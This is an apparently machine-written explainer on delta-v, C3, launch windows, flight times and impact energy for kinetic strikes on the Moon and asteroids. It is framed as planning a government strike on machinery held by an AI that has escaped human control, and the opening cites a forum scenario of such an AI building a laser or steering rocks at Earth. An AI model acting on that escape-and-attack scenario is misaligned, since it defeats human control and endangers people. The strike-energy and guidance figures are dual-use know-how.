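# Delta-v, flight times and launch windows for strike missions to the Moon and asteroids

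## What do delta-v, transfer orbits and launch windows mean?

Engineers use delta-v, transfer orbits and launch windows to plan flights beyond Earth orbit, and the same rules apply whether a flight carries instruments or ends in a deliberate collision. Suppose an AI outside human control runs machinery on the Moon or an asteroid. A government on Earth knows where the machinery is, has a rocket and payload ready, and wants to know how soon they could hit the target. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be …*, gives a reason for haste: a hostile AI that escaped into space could use the resources there to build a giant laser, or could steer a large space rock at Earth. One commenter replied that big structures in space are fragile and that a projectile from Earth might wreck one cheaply, but the projectile would still have to arrive in time. No AI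 holds such an outpost today, but companies plan to put machinery of this kind in space. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, reported that SpaceX intends to make AI satellites in lunar factories, and that NASA has picked eight companies to compete for up to $10 billion of contracts to carry equipment to the Moon. Musk told investors in August 2026 that robots would largely staff the factories, though Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, noted that his timelines don't always hold up.

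### Why distance is priced in speed

The International Space Station orbits about 400 km up, roughly as far as Houston is from Dallas. An astronaut on board made that comparison in Smithsonian magazine's *The Tyranny (and Power) of Rocket Travel* to argue that space is remote because of the energy it takes to get there. Each kilogram of the astronaut's body had gained about 32 megajoules on the ride up, seven times what a kilogram of TNT holds. Lifting a kilogram by 400 km takes a little under 4 megajoules, and nearly all the rest goes into moving it sideways at 7.7 km/s. The craft would drop straight back down without this sideways speed, which keeps it falling around the Earth with no need for an engine.

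Space has no air to slow a spacecraft, so after firing its engine for a few minutes it can coast for hundreds of millions of kilometres without using propellant. It needs propellant only to change speed or direction. Delta-v is the sum of all the changes that the engines must supply, in km/s. Distance affects how long a flight lasts, but it is a poor guide to how big a rocket the flight needs. According to Moon Monday's *Rocket equation 101*, a rocket leaving the Moon's surface for the asteroid belt needs at least 40% less "energy" (the article uses the word loosely, for delta-v) than one leaving the surface of Mars, although Mars is about 75 million km nearer the belt. This is because Mars has much stronger gravity to escape.

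The rocket equation converts delta-v into mass:

delta-v = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

The starting mass is the final mass plus the propellant, and ln is the natural logarithm. The starting mass therefore equals the final mass multiplied by e^(delta-v ÷ exhaust speed). A good engine burning liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so each extra km/s of delta-v multiplies the starting mass by e^(1/4.4), or about 1.26. For one tonne of final mass, a delta-v of 5 km/s requires a starting mass of 3.1 tonnes, and 10 km/s requires 9.7 tonnes.

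That is the propellant needed for a fixed payload. If a government already has its rocket, the starting mass can't grow, and Taylor, McDowell and Elvis (2018) point out in *A Delta-V map of the known Main Belt Asteroids* that the delivered mass then shrinks by the same factor. In practice the payload shrinks faster than that, because the final mass includes empty tanks and engines, which don't get lighter when the target is harder to reach. According to Moon Monday's figures, the Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon was about 85% fuel and 13% structure, leaving 2% for the spacecraft.

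The climb from the ground to low Earth orbit, a circular orbit a few hundred kilometres up, takes more delta-v than any other part of the trip. Moon Monday puts it at almost three times the delta-v needed to go from that orbit to the Moon. Every mission has to make this climb, so delta-v is usually counted from low Earth orbit. A circular orbit at 200 km is a convenient starting point.

### Escape speed, excess speed and C3

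How much speed does a given trip need? One equation gives most of the answer. A coasting spacecraft trades speed for height, like a ball thrown upwards, and the sum of its energy of motion and its energy of position stays constant. For an orbit this works out as

v² = μ × (2/r − 1/a)

where v is the speed, r is the distance from the centre of the body it orbits, and a is half the length of the orbit's long axis. The constant μ measures the strength of that body's gravity; for Earth it is 398,600 km³/s². Textbooks call this the energy equation or the vis-viva equation.

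On a circular orbit r and a are equal, so v² = μ/r, which gives an orbital speed of 7.78 km/s at 200 km altitude (6,578 km from Earth's centre). An orbit that just escapes is infinitely long, so the 1/a term is zero and v² = 2μ/r, which gives an escape speed of 11.01 km/s at the same altitude. Escape speed is always the square root of two times the circular speed at the same altitude, or about 41% more. A craft in this low Earth orbit therefore needs another 3.22 km/s to escape Earth.

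A craft that leaves at exactly escape speed slows down all the way out and has, in the end, no speed left relative to Earth. If it leaves faster, some speed remains. This is the excess speed, and it is what carries the craft to another orbit around the Sun. The leftover follows from the squares of the speeds:

(excess speed)² = (speed after the burn)² − (escape speed)²

Engineers call the left-hand side C3 and measure it in km²/s². A C3 of 25 means an excess speed of 5 km/s. Uphoff (2001), in *The History of the Term C3*, traced the name to a constant labelled c₃ in a 1914 celestial mechanics textbook by Forest Ray Moulton, whose notation Vic Clarke of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory followed in a 1960 technical report. Launch-vehicle performance documents still give payload capacity as a function of C3, so a planner who knows a mission's C3 can look up how much a rocket can carry.

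C3 is negative for a craft that never escapes Earth's gravity. A spacecraft on a minimum-energy path to the Moon has a C3 of about −2, because the Moon orbits the Earth and a craft can reach it without escaping.

### Why the engine should fire close to Earth

Suppose a craft in low Earth orbit has enough propellant to escape with 1 km/s of delta-v left over. If it escapes first, coasts until it is almost at rest relative to Earth, and then uses the remaining 1 km/s, its excess speed will be 1 km/s. If it burns all its propellant at once in low orbit, it will leave at 12.01 km/s instead of 11.01, and the formula above gives an excess speed of 4.8 km/s.

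This is the Oberth effect, named after the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the same push adds more energy to a craft that is already moving fast, and a craft moves fastest when it is deep in Earth's gravity. A push of 1 km/s adds 0.5 megajoules to each kilogram of a craft at rest, and 11.5 megajoules to each kilogram of a craft moving at 11 km/s. The extra energy comes from the propellant, which was also moving fast before the burn. Exhaust from a burn near Earth gives up energy to the craft and is left too slow to escape, while exhaust from a burn far out carries its share of the energy away.

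MIT OpenCourseWare's *16.50 Lecture 4* compares the two plans and derives the general rule. Escape speed and excess speed add directly in the two-step plan, but in the combined burn they add as squares, like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. The figures below are for a departure from a 200 km orbit.

| Excess speed wanted (km/s) | C3 (km²/s²) | Delta-v, one low burn (km/s) | Delta-v, escape first and burn again far out (km/s) |
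|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.27 | 4.22 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.63 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.31 | 8.22 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.09 | 13.22 |

For an excess speed of 5 km/s and an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, the single burn requires 2.7 tonnes of starting mass per tonne of final mass, compared with 6.5 tonnes for the two-step plan.

This saving shrinks as excess speed rises. Going from 0 to 3 km/s of excess speed takes only 0.4 km/s of extra delta-v, while going from 5 to 10 km/s takes 2.8 km/s. A faster trip therefore needs little extra delta-v at first, but further increases in excess speed need an amount closer to the speed gained.

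### The Hohmann transfer, and why faster routes cost more

Beyond about 1 million km from Earth, the Sun's gravity becomes the main influence on a spacecraft. The textbook chapter *Interplanetary Travel* therefore splits a journey to another planet into three stages, each with only one body's gravity included: away from Earth, around the Sun, and in towards the target. For an asteroid, the last stage can almost be ignored because the target's gravity is so weak. Even Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, has a surface gravity of only about 3% of Earth's, and Taylor and colleagues treat the pull of asteroids as negligible when calculating delta-v.

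A spacecraft on the launch pad is already in orbit around the Sun, as NASA's *Trajectories* puts it, because Earth carries it along at 29.8 km/s. In the middle stage, the excess speed is added to Earth's speed or subtracted from it. A craft that leaves in the direction of Earth's motion moves faster than Earth and swings away from the Sun, while one that leaves in the opposite direction moves slower and falls inwards.

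In 1925 the German engineer Walter Hohmann described a fuel-saving route between two orbits, now called the Hohmann transfer. It follows half of an ellipse that just touches the starting orbit at one end and the target's orbit at the other. The craft makes one burn to get onto the ellipse and another at the far end to match the target's speed. A craft that only has to hit its target can skip the second burn. For two circular orbits in the same plane, the Hohmann transfer is normally the two-burn route that uses the least fuel.

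Mars, for example, orbits 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth does. Using the energy equation with the Sun's μ, we find that a craft must start at 32.7 km/s to follow the half-ellipse there. Earth's orbital motion supplies 29.8 km/s of that, so the excess speed is 2.9 km/s and the C3 is 8.7. The burn from low Earth orbit is 3.6 km/s. The craft slows to 21.5 km/s by the time it reaches Mars's orbit, and Mars, moving at 24.1 km/s, catches up with it at about 2.6 km/s. Real launches need somewhat more energy than this ideal. MAVEN, a NASA Mars orbiter, left Earth in 2013 with a C3 of 12.2.

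The route needs little delta-v because the whole burn adds to the speed the craft already has. A burn pointed straight away from the Sun is at right angles to the craft's 29.8 km/s of sideways motion, so it adds little to the craft's total speed. Reaching the orbit of Mars that way would take an excess speed of 10.2 km/s instead of 2.9, and a burn from low Earth orbit of about 7.3 km/s, twice as much as the first route needs.

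The Hohmann transfer is also slow, for two reasons. The craft has to travel halfway around the Sun, and it covers the outer part of the trip at its lowest speed because it has only just enough energy to get there. If a craft instead leaves in the same direction with an excess speed of 5 km/s, its ellipse reaches out to 2.1 times Earth's distance from the Sun, so it crosses the orbit of Mars after a shorter arc, while still moving outward. The departure burn goes up from 3.6 to 4.3 km/s, which requires only about a sixth more starting mass. The bigger change is at arrival. The craft cuts across the path of Mars at an angle, and the closing speed (the speed of the craft relative to its target) rises from 2.6 to about 9 km/s, ignoring the pull of Mars itself. A mission that has to stop needs another large burn to cancel that speed, but one that is meant to collide does not.

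Asteroids fit the Hohmann ideal less well than planets do because their orbits are often stretched and tilted. Turning a fast-moving craft into a tilted plane uses propellant without getting it any farther out. To deal with this, Taylor and colleagues worked out a two-burn scheme and a three-burn scheme for the main belt. In the three-burn scheme, the middle burn only turns the path towards the asteroid's plane. A Hohmann figure for an asteroid is therefore a first estimate, and the actual delta-v depends on the particular asteroid.

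### Why the launch has to wait for the target

ESA's *Interplanetary trajectories* compares spaceflight to a trip from Amsterdam to Paris in which Paris keeps changing its distance and direction. Before each trip, the traveller would have to work out where Paris was going to be on arrival and whether there was enough fuel to get there, and might have to wait for it to come nearer. In spaceflight, the departure point is moving as well.

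A craft on a Hohmann transfer arrives on the opposite side of the Sun from where it started. The launch date fixes the arrival point, and the target has to reach it at the same time as the craft. In the Mars example, Mars covers about 136 degrees of its orbit while the craft travels 180 degrees, so Mars has to be about 44 degrees ahead of Earth at launch. If it is 90 degrees ahead, it will have passed the arrival point before the craft gets there. The required alignment recurs about every 25 months for Mars and every 19 months for Venus. This interval, called the synodic period, depends on the orbital periods of Earth and the target.

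A launch window is the span of time in which a given rocket can reach a given target. Leaving at the ideal moment takes the least delta-v. A craft that leaves a day or a week earlier or later can still get there on a slightly different path, provided its rocket can supply the small amount of extra delta-v. NASA's *Launch Window* gives the usual length of the window for interplanetary trips as several days or weeks. A more powerful rocket, or a lighter payload on the same rocket, widens it. The time of day also matters, because the Earth turns and the launch site lines up with the required direction of departure only at certain times. Even on a good date, the rocket may have only minutes or hours in which to launch.

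A spacecraft that passes close behind a moving planet gains speed while using almost no fuel, so a longer flight can save some propellant. The Challenger accident left Galileo's planners short of rocket power, so they sent the spacecraft to Jupiter by way of one pass of Venus and two of Earth, according to *Interplanetary Travel*. But each flyby adds distance and another moving body to line up, which makes the method a poor choice for urgent missions.

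### The three classes of target

Astronomers usually measure distances within the solar system in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the average distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km. The time an object takes to orbit the Sun, called its period, depends only on the size of its orbit. The period in years equals the object's average distance from the Sun, in AU, raised to the power 1.5. This rule gives the periods of the asteroids below.

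| Target | Orbit | Distance from Earth | Orbital period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | Around Earth | 384,400 km on average | 27.3 days |
| Near-Earth asteroids | Around the Sun, coming within 1.3 AU of it | From less than the Moon's distance to several AU | Mostly about 1 to 4 years (Bennu 1.2, Eros 1.8) |
| Main-belt asteroids | Around the Sun, mostly at 2.1 to 3.3 AU | Roughly 1 to 4 AU | About 3 to 6 years (Vesta 3.6, Ceres 4.6) |

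The Moon is well inside the region where Earth's gravity dominates, so a craft going there does not need the Sun-centred stage. The Moon's distance from Earth also varies little.

Some near-Earth asteroids have orbits so similar to Earth's that a spacecraft needs hardly any excess speed to reach them, while others cross Earth's path on long, tilted ellipses. An asteroid's average distance from Earth is a poor guide to how easy it is to reach. It can pass closer than the Moon in one year and be on the far side of the Sun in another. If its orbital period is close to a year, it may stay hard to reach for a long time, because it gains or loses so little ground on Earth with each orbit.

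The main belt lies between Mars and Jupiter. Ceres, 2.77 AU from the Sun, is about 1.8 AU from Earth when the two are on the same side of the Sun and 3.8 AU when they are on opposite sides, or very roughly 270 to 560 million km. The belt also holds most of the raw material. Taylor and colleagues put its mass at about a million times that of all the near-Earth objects combined. The largest near-Earth asteroid, Ganymed, is 33 km across, and about a thousand asteroids in the belt are bigger.

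## How much cheaper is it to hit a target than to land on it?

An intercept is a flight that reaches its target without braking. In a rendezvous, the craft brakes to match the target's motion, and a landing is a rendezvous that ends on the ground. From low Earth orbit, landing on the Moon takes about 1.8 times the delta-v of hitting it, and a rendezvous with Ceres takes twice the delta-v of an intercept. For distant targets the difference in mass is larger still, because the departure burn has to accelerate the braking propellant as well as the payload.

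### What braking costs at the Moon and at Ceres

To follow a half-ellipse from a 200 km Earth orbit out to the Moon's distance, a craft must leave at 10.92 km/s, which is 3.13 km/s faster than it is already moving. By the far end it has slowed to 0.19 km/s, and the Moon, moving at 1.02 km/s, catches up with it at about 0.83 km/s. The Moon's gravity would accelerate an object from rest far away to 2.38 km/s at the surface, the Moon's escape speed. The two speeds combine as squares, so the craft hits at √(0.83² + 2.38²) = 2.52 km/s. A hit therefore needs only the 3.13 km/s departure burn. A landing also has to cancel the 2.52 km/s, plus a little more because the engine must hold the craft up against gravity while it brakes. The total is about 5.7 km/s, and real landers use more.

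A Hohmann transfer to Ceres takes well over a year and requires a departure burn of 4.91 km/s. On arrival, Ceres overtakes the slower craft at a relative speed of 4.86 km/s, which the craft has to make up if it is to rendezvous. The table uses an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s throughout.

| Mission from a 200 km orbit | Delta-v (km/s) | Starting mass per tonne of final mass (tonnes) | Final mass from 100 tonnes in orbit (tonnes) |
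|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the Moon | 3.13 | 2.04 | 49 |
| Land on the Moon | 5.7 | 3.65 | 27 |
| Hit Ceres | 4.91 | 3.05 | 33 |
| Match speed with Ceres | 9.77 | 9.21 | 11 |

Hitting Ceres takes less delta-v than landing on the Moon, although Ceres is about a thousand times farther away. The same rocket can deliver nearly twice as much mass to the Moon, and three times as much to Ceres, if the payload doesn't have to stop.

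These figures understate the starting mass needed for rendezvous missions because they assume the same hydrogen engine for both burns. Liquid hydrogen boils off during a long coast, so spacecraft usually brake with propellants that can be stored for longer but have a lower exhaust speed. In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) assumed engines of this kind, with an exhaust speed of about 3.1 km/s, for missions to an asteroid about 60 m across that for a time seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. Braking at Ceres with a similar engine raises the starting mass from about 9 tonnes per tonne of final mass to about 14.

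On 5 August 2026, the discarded upper stage of a Falcon 9 accidentally hit the Moon at 2.43 km/s, close to the calculated speed, with its engine dead. Project Pluto's *Upper stage impacting the moon on 2026 August 5* (2026) reports that the stage had sent two landers, Blue Ghost and Hakuto-R, towards the Moon in January 2025 and had orbited the Earth ever since. The landers needed working engines to set down gently, and Hakuto-R still crashed, after controllers lost contact with it about 90 seconds before landing. NASA deliberately crashed the upper stages of several Apollo rockets into the Moon at about 2.6 km/s to shake the seismometers that astronauts had left there.

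### Moving the cost from arrival to departure

Planners can make the last braking burn small, but the spacecraft must then do more manoeuvring earlier in the flight. Hera, a European Space Agency (ESA) probe, reached the asteroid Didymos and its small moon Dimorphos in late 2026, four years after NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos at full speed. Hera only had to slow from 285 metres per second to 1 relative to the asteroids, as ABC Color's *Hera afronta una fase clave para estudiar el primer asteroide desviado* (2026) reported. ESA (2026) planned to do most of this in two burns, of 93 minutes and about 31 minutes. Hera needed so little braking because it had spent two years bringing its orbit closer to theirs, with two deep-space burns and a flyby of Mars.

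2024 YR4 is a harder case, because its orbit runs from inside Earth's out to more than 4 AU. A craft that only has to hit it or fly past can leave Earth at the right time with almost no excess speed and wait for the asteroid to cross Earth's orbit. For a rendezvous, *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Hibberd and Eubanks, 2026) describes a route that starts with an excess speed of 9 km/s, passes Earth twice and takes more than eight years. A direct rendezvous needs an excess speed of about 13 km/s, which carries the craft to the outer part of the asteroid's orbit, where the asteroid moves slowly and a burn of less than 0.5 km/s is enough to match its velocity. From a 200 km orbit, the total delta-v is about 3.2 km/s for the hit, about 7.5 km/s for the eight-year rendezvous, and between 9 and 10 km/s for the direct rendezvous.

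### Faster routes deliver less mass but more energy

A government in a hurry would choose a faster route than the Hohmann transfer. Suppose the craft leaves for Ceres's orbit in the same direction as before, but with an excess speed of 10 km/s instead of 6.3. The departure burn rises from 4.9 to 7.1 km/s, and the closing speed rises from 4.9 to 16 km/s because the craft now crosses Ceres's path at a steep angle. Of 100 tonnes in low Earth orbit, 20 tonnes arrive instead of 33. If tanks and engines account for 10 tonnes in each case, the payload falls from 23 tonnes to 10.

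A rendezvous is not feasible on this route. Cancelling 16 km/s on arrival would bring the total delta-v to 23 km/s, and even with hydrogen engines, each tonne of final mass would require about 190 tonnes at the start. Not stopping saves more delta-v on faster routes.

An impactor does its damage through its closing speed. Its kinetic energy per kilogram, in megajoules, is half the square of that speed in km/s. For comparison, a kilogram of TNT releases 4.184 megajoules.

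- At 2.5 km/s, about the speed of an unbraked fall onto the Moon, each kilogram carries 3.1 megajoules, equal to 0.75 kg of TNT.
- At 6 km/s it carries 18 megajoules, or 4.3 kg of TNT.
- At 16 km/s it carries 128 megajoules, or about 31 kg of TNT.

Above 2.9 km/s, a lump of metal carries more kinetic energy than its own weight of TNT. In the Ceres example, the Hohmann route delivers the equivalent of about 90 tonnes of TNT if everything that arrives hits the target, and the faster route delivers about 610 tonnes with three-fifths of the mass. Going even faster adds little. At an excess speed of 15 km/s, the craft would close at 25 km/s, but only 8.6 tonnes would arrive, with energy equivalent to about 630 tonnes of TNT.

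The payload of existing rockets falls in much the same way as launch energy rises. For 2024 YR4, Barbee and colleagues give impactor masses of 11.8 tonnes at a C3 of 12, 8.9 tonnes at 26 and 4.0 tonnes at 61. Hibberd and Eubanks put an expendable Falcon Heavy at 2.1 tonnes for a C3 of 81. The 11.8-tonne impactor has the lowest launch energy of Barbee's three but would still arrive at 21 km/s. Most of that speed comes from the motion of the asteroid, which crosses Earth's orbit, so an attacker needs almost no extra launch energy to hit a target like this at high speed.

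The damage done by a given amount of energy depends on the projectile and the ground it hits. In *Assessment of the 5 August 2026 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Lunar Impact*, Anjum (2026) took the stage's mass as 4,000 kg and calculated an impact energy of 2.8 tonnes of TNT. ETV Bharat's *First Look Revealed* (2026) gives DART's mass as 580 kg and its impact speed as about 6.1 km/s, so its impact energy was about 2.6 tonnes, nearly the same as the stage's with about a seventh of the mass.

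The two impacts had very different results. The Falcon stage left a crater about 18 m across and less than 3 m deep. A standard formula for compact projectiles predicted 46 to 57 m across, and Anjum attributes the difference to the stage being a long, hollow tube. On Dimorphos, which is about 151 m wide, the crater covers the whole side that DART struck, and hundreds of boulders are floating around the two asteroids, as The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* reported. Dimorphos has almost no gravity to hold loose rock in place. Machinery a few tens of metres from the Falcon crater might well have survived, though flying debris could have damaged it.

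### Guiding a fast arrival

A kinetic strike therefore has to be accurate. Tracking from Earth brings the craft near the target, and then its own camera has to find the target so that the engines can correct the path. The change in velocity needed is roughly the sideways error divided by the time left. Correcting a 100 km error takes 2.3 m/s with 12 hours to go, 28 m/s with one hour, and 1.7 km/s with one minute. A faster craft has less time between detecting the target and reaching it. If a camera can pick out the target from 250,000 km, the craft has almost 12 hours at 6 km/s, but less than 3 hours at 25 km/s.

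Barbee and colleagues require detection at least 12 hours before intercept. They modelled DART's camera on an approach to 2024 YR4 at 24.7 km/s, their fastest case, and found that it would detect the faintest plausible version of the asteroid about 25 hours before intercept. They say later detection might work in some circumstances, but the craft might then have to steer itself. On some of their routes, a radio signal takes 5 to 10 minutes to travel between Earth and the craft, so controllers couldn't help in the last few minutes. They also modelled proximity fuzing, which was reliable up to about 15 km/s and mostly failed at 20 km/s and above.

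On the routes to 2024 YR4 that need the least delta-v, Hibberd and Eubanks found that the craft approaches from the asteroid's dark side and sees it mostly as a silhouette. They also found routes with a C3 of about 8 on which the asteroid is almost fully lit. From low Earth orbit, that adds only about 0.4 km/s, which seems worthwhile to be able to see the target.

In *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense*, Chabot, Atchison and colleagues (2024) computed millions of routes to 2,340 potentially hazardous asteroids, after shifting each one along its orbit so that it would pass close to Earth in the early 2030s. To reach more than 90% of the asteroids, a spacecraft had to handle closing speeds of up to 25 km/s and targets that were only half lit. The team expects navigation to be one of the largest technical problems, partly because its reference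 target is only 50 m across.

A craft could see a large asteroid like Ceres, which is over 900 km across, from very far away, but an outpost there would be a small spot on the surface. Ceres also turns once every nine hours, so a craft that arrived a few hours off schedule could find the outpost on the far side. An outpost on the Moon would be easier to hit, because the Moon turns slowly and is mapped in detail. Observers predicted where the uncontrolled Falcon stage would fall to within about a kilometre, even though sunlight had been pushing it unpredictably for months. A guided craft should be much more accurate than that, and it would need to be in order to hit an outpost.

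### When a slower arrival is worth the cost

A craft passing at 25 km/s covers 1,000 km in 40 seconds, so it has little time to observe its target. Hera, which began work in November 2026 at 25 to 30 km from its asteroids, can study them for months. That access is worth the extra delta-v when a government isn't sure what it is aiming at. Barbee and colleagues could only narrow the mass of 2024 YR4 to between about 51,000 and 711,000 tonnes, and concluded that nobody could confidently design an impactor to deflect it without a visit first. Attackers targeting an AI's outpost might instead need to learn which structure holds the computers, whether some of the others are decoys, and whether machinery has already spread to a second site.

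A flyby could answer some of these questions without braking. Chabot and colleagues want images at half a metre per pixel, sharp enough to show features the size of a small spacecraft. They favour a flyby when warning is short and expect that longer warning would often allow a rendezvous.

Checking the result of a strike can also require a spacecraft that stops at the target. Astronomers knew from the change in Dimorphos's orbit that DART's impact had worked, but only Hera, four years later, showed what it had done to the asteroid itself. After the Falcon impact on the Moon, this took days because orbiters were already there. South Korea's Danuri photographed the site within hours, and NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter measured the crater about a week later. For 2024 YR4, Barbee and colleagues would send an observer craft to arrive about two months before the impactor, so the strike would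 also require a rendezvous.

A spacecraft also has to stop if it must place its payload precisely, such as a robot that has to cut a particular power cable, or if a government wants to capture the computers intact. The rendezvous missions that Barbee and colleagues planned for deflecting the asteroid would arrive 30 days early to survey it before acting. These missions need a lot of propellant. In one typical case, it makes up 3.3 of the 5.6 tonnes that leave Earth, and 2.2 tonnes reach the asteroid. A craft that waits beside an outpost for a month is also an easy target, because a hostile AI would have that time to disable it.

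## How soon could a strike reach the Moon?

A rocket in a 200 km orbit can hit the Moon about two days after its departure burn with a delta-v of 3.22 km/s, or in a little over a day with 3.67 km/s. A single launch site can begin the trip about twice a day, with a longest wait of around 14 hours. These figures apply to the Moon's near side. Reaching an outpost in the middle of the far side takes about three days, and reaching one just behind the Moon's eastern edge takes more than five.

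### What a faster flight costs

On the cheapest route the craft coasts along half an ellipse that reaches from the low orbit out to the Moon's distance. The coast takes

time = π × √(a³ ÷ μ)

where a is again half the ellipse's long axis, here 195,489 km. The answer is 430,000 seconds, or 5.0 days. A craft that leaves at exactly escape speed follows a parabola instead. To climb from its lowest point, at distance q from the Earth's centre, to a distance r, it needs

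time = √(2 ÷ μ) × (r + 2q) × √(r − q) ÷ 3

With q at 6,578 km and r at 384,400 km, the formula gives a flight time of 182,000 seconds, or 51 hours. Faster craft follow hyperbolas, which need a longer formula of the same kind.

| Delta-v (km/s) | C3 (km²/s²) | Flight time | Impact speed (km/s) | Mass arriving from 100 tonnes in orbit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.13 | −2 | 5.0 days | 2.5 | 49 |
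| 3.22 | 0 | 2.1 days | 2.9 | 48 |
| 3.67 | 10 | 27 hours | 4.3 | 43 |
| 4.5 | 30 | 18 hours | 6.2 | 36 |
| 7.1 | 100 | 10 hours | 10.4 | 20 |

The masses assume a hydrogen engine with an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s. The impact speeds include the effect of the Moon's gravity, but the flight times omit it, which matters only for the slowest flights. Braud (1963), in *Preliminary Investigation of the Astronautics of Earth-Moon Transits*, included the Moon's gravity in computations at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and found that a flight of about 110 hours needs the lowest departure speed. The formula above gives 120 hours.

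The first 0.1 km/s saves almost three days because a craft on the route that needs the least delta-v has almost no speed left when it gets near the Moon. It covers the first half of the distance in 22 hours and needs another four days for the second half. A craft that leaves at escape speed covers the first half in 18 hours and the second half in 32 hours.

The two craft leave Earth at nearly the same speed, 10.92 and 11.01 km/s, but the squares of these speeds differ by about 2 km²/s². By the time the craft reach the Moon's distance, Earth's gravity has reduced both squares by the same amount, as in the energy equation, so the difference remains. The slower craft has stopped climbing there, while the faster one is still moving outward at 1.4 km/s, the square root of that difference.

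Once the craft has more speed than it needs to reach the Moon, adding delta-v saves much less time. Each extra 0.1 km/s saves about five hours between 3.22 and 3.67 km/s, about one hour between 3.67 and 4.5 km/s, and only 17 minutes between 4.5 and 7.1 km/s. At these higher delta-vs, the craft coasts at close to its excess speed for most of the way, so the flight time is roughly the distance divided by that speed. A five-hour flight would need an excess speed of a little over 20 km/s and a delta-v above 15 km/s, which means starting with more than 30 tonnes in orbit for each tonne that arrives.

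With a fixed rocket, shortening the flight from five days to two reduces the mass that arrives by only one tonne out of 49. Shortening it to 27 hours removes another five tonnes. The faster flight also hits harder. Everything that arrives after a 27-hour flight carries the energy of about 95 tonnes of TNT, compared with 37 for the five-day flight. A ten-hour flight would deliver about 260 tonnes of TNT, but if tanks and engines make up 10 tonnes of what arrives, only 10 tonnes are left for the payload. That flight would make sense only if giving the target 17 hours less warning mattered more than the lost payload.

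These times vary a little with the Moon's distance, which ranges from roughly 363,000 to 405,000 km over a month. A craft that leaves at escape speed takes 47 hours to cover the shorter distance and 55 to cover the longer one.

### What real flights took

The first craft to hit the Moon, the Soviet Union's 390 kg Luna 2, launched on 12 September 1959 and arrived in 38 hours. By the formulas above, a 38-hour flight needs a delta-v of about 3.35 km/s from a 200 km orbit and ends at about 3.4 km/s, close to the reported impact speed of about 3.3 km/s. Luna 2 flew to the Moon without orbiting the Earth first, and it had no engine to correct its course. An earlier probe, Luna 1, had missed by almost 6,000 km. Controllers tracked Luna 2 by radio and predicted the moment of impact to within three minutes.

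The Apollo missions were slower. Wheeler's *Apollo lunar landing launch window* lists arrival times ranging from 69 hours after launch for Apollo 8 to 86 hours for Apollo 17, including about three hours in Earth orbit. Partly for safety, planners wanted a free return, a path that swings around the Moon and falls back to Earth if the engine fails. All such paths take between 60 and 80 hours to reach the Moon. Later missions started on a free return and left it once the crew had checked the engine.

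Braking was another reason to fly slowly. Braud totaled the delta-v for the departure burn, course corrections and arrival, and found that a 66-hour flight needs 128 m/s more than a 90-hour flight. By the formulas above, only about 30 m/s of this is for the departure burn. A craft that hits the Moon at full speed doesn't need most of the rest, so Apollo's flight times are a poor guide to how long a strike would take.

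Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, was slower still. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) reports that the departure burn began at 7:49 p.m. Eastern time on 2 April. The crew passed closest to the Moon at 7:00 p.m. on 6 April, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6*, so the coast took 95 hours. Before the burn, they had spent a day in high Earth orbit testing the life-support systems, so the trip to the Moon took five days from launch. Artemis II also flew a free return, when the Moon was near the far end of its range. For reasons related to its crew, it took about three times as long as Luna 2 had in 1959.

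New Horizons, a probe to Pluto, shows how fast an existing rocket can make the trip. It passed the Moon's distance nine hours after its launch in 2006, according to NASA's *15 Years Ago* (2021). It left Earth at 36,000 miles per hour (16.1 km/s). Leaving a 200 km orbit at that speed takes 8.3 km/s of delta-v, and the formula gives a flight time of 8.9 hours. But New Horizons was small, at 1,050 pounds (about 480 kg) according to its builder, Johns Hopkins APL, and it launched on a large Atlas V rocket with an extra solid-fuel stage. If it had hit the Moon, it would have struck at about 12 km/s, with the energy of about 8 tonnes of TNT. That is about three times the energy of the Falcon stage that hit in August 2026, from about an eighth of the mass.

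### Two chances a day

A launch to the Moon has to wait for the Earth's rotation to line up the launch site with the required trajectory. It doesn't have to wait months for the Moon to come within reach, because the Moon always orbits Earth at about the same distance.

On the route that needs the least delta-v, the craft travels 180 degrees around the Earth, so its departure burn must happen on the opposite side of the Earth from where the Moon will be on arrival, a point Wheeler calls the Moon's antipode. The Moon moves about 13 degrees a day, so planners aim about 66 degrees ahead of the Moon's position at departure for a five-day flight and about 15 degrees ahead for a 27-hour flight.

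Faster paths are straighter. A craft at escape speed travels 165 degrees around the Earth on its way to the Moon, compared with only 111 degrees on the ten-hour flight. Their burns therefore come about 15 and 69 degrees past the antipode. Braud found that the possible burn points form a ring on the Earth's surface, which widens as the flight gets shorter. The Moon's future position must still lie in the plane of the craft's orbit, unless the craft uses propellant to change that plane.

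That condition sets the launch time. Launch azimuth is the compass direction in which a rocket leaves, in degrees clockwise from north, so 90 degrees is due east. For a given azimuth, the plane of the orbit that a rocket on the pad would enter turns with the Earth and crosses the Moon's future position twice a day. Launching from Florida at one of these times puts the departure burn over the Atlantic or Indian Ocean, and launching at the other puts it over the Pacific.

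With a single launch azimuth, each chance would last only a moment, so controllers change the azimuth as time passes to keep the window open for hours. Apollo rockets could leave Florida at any azimuth from 72 to 108 degrees, and a later launch needed a larger one. Apollo 17's window opened at 72 degrees, but a fault in the countdown equipment delayed the launch by 2 hours 40 minutes. The rocket left at 91.5 degrees and still reached the Moon. The Apollo windows lasted from 2 hours 37 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes.

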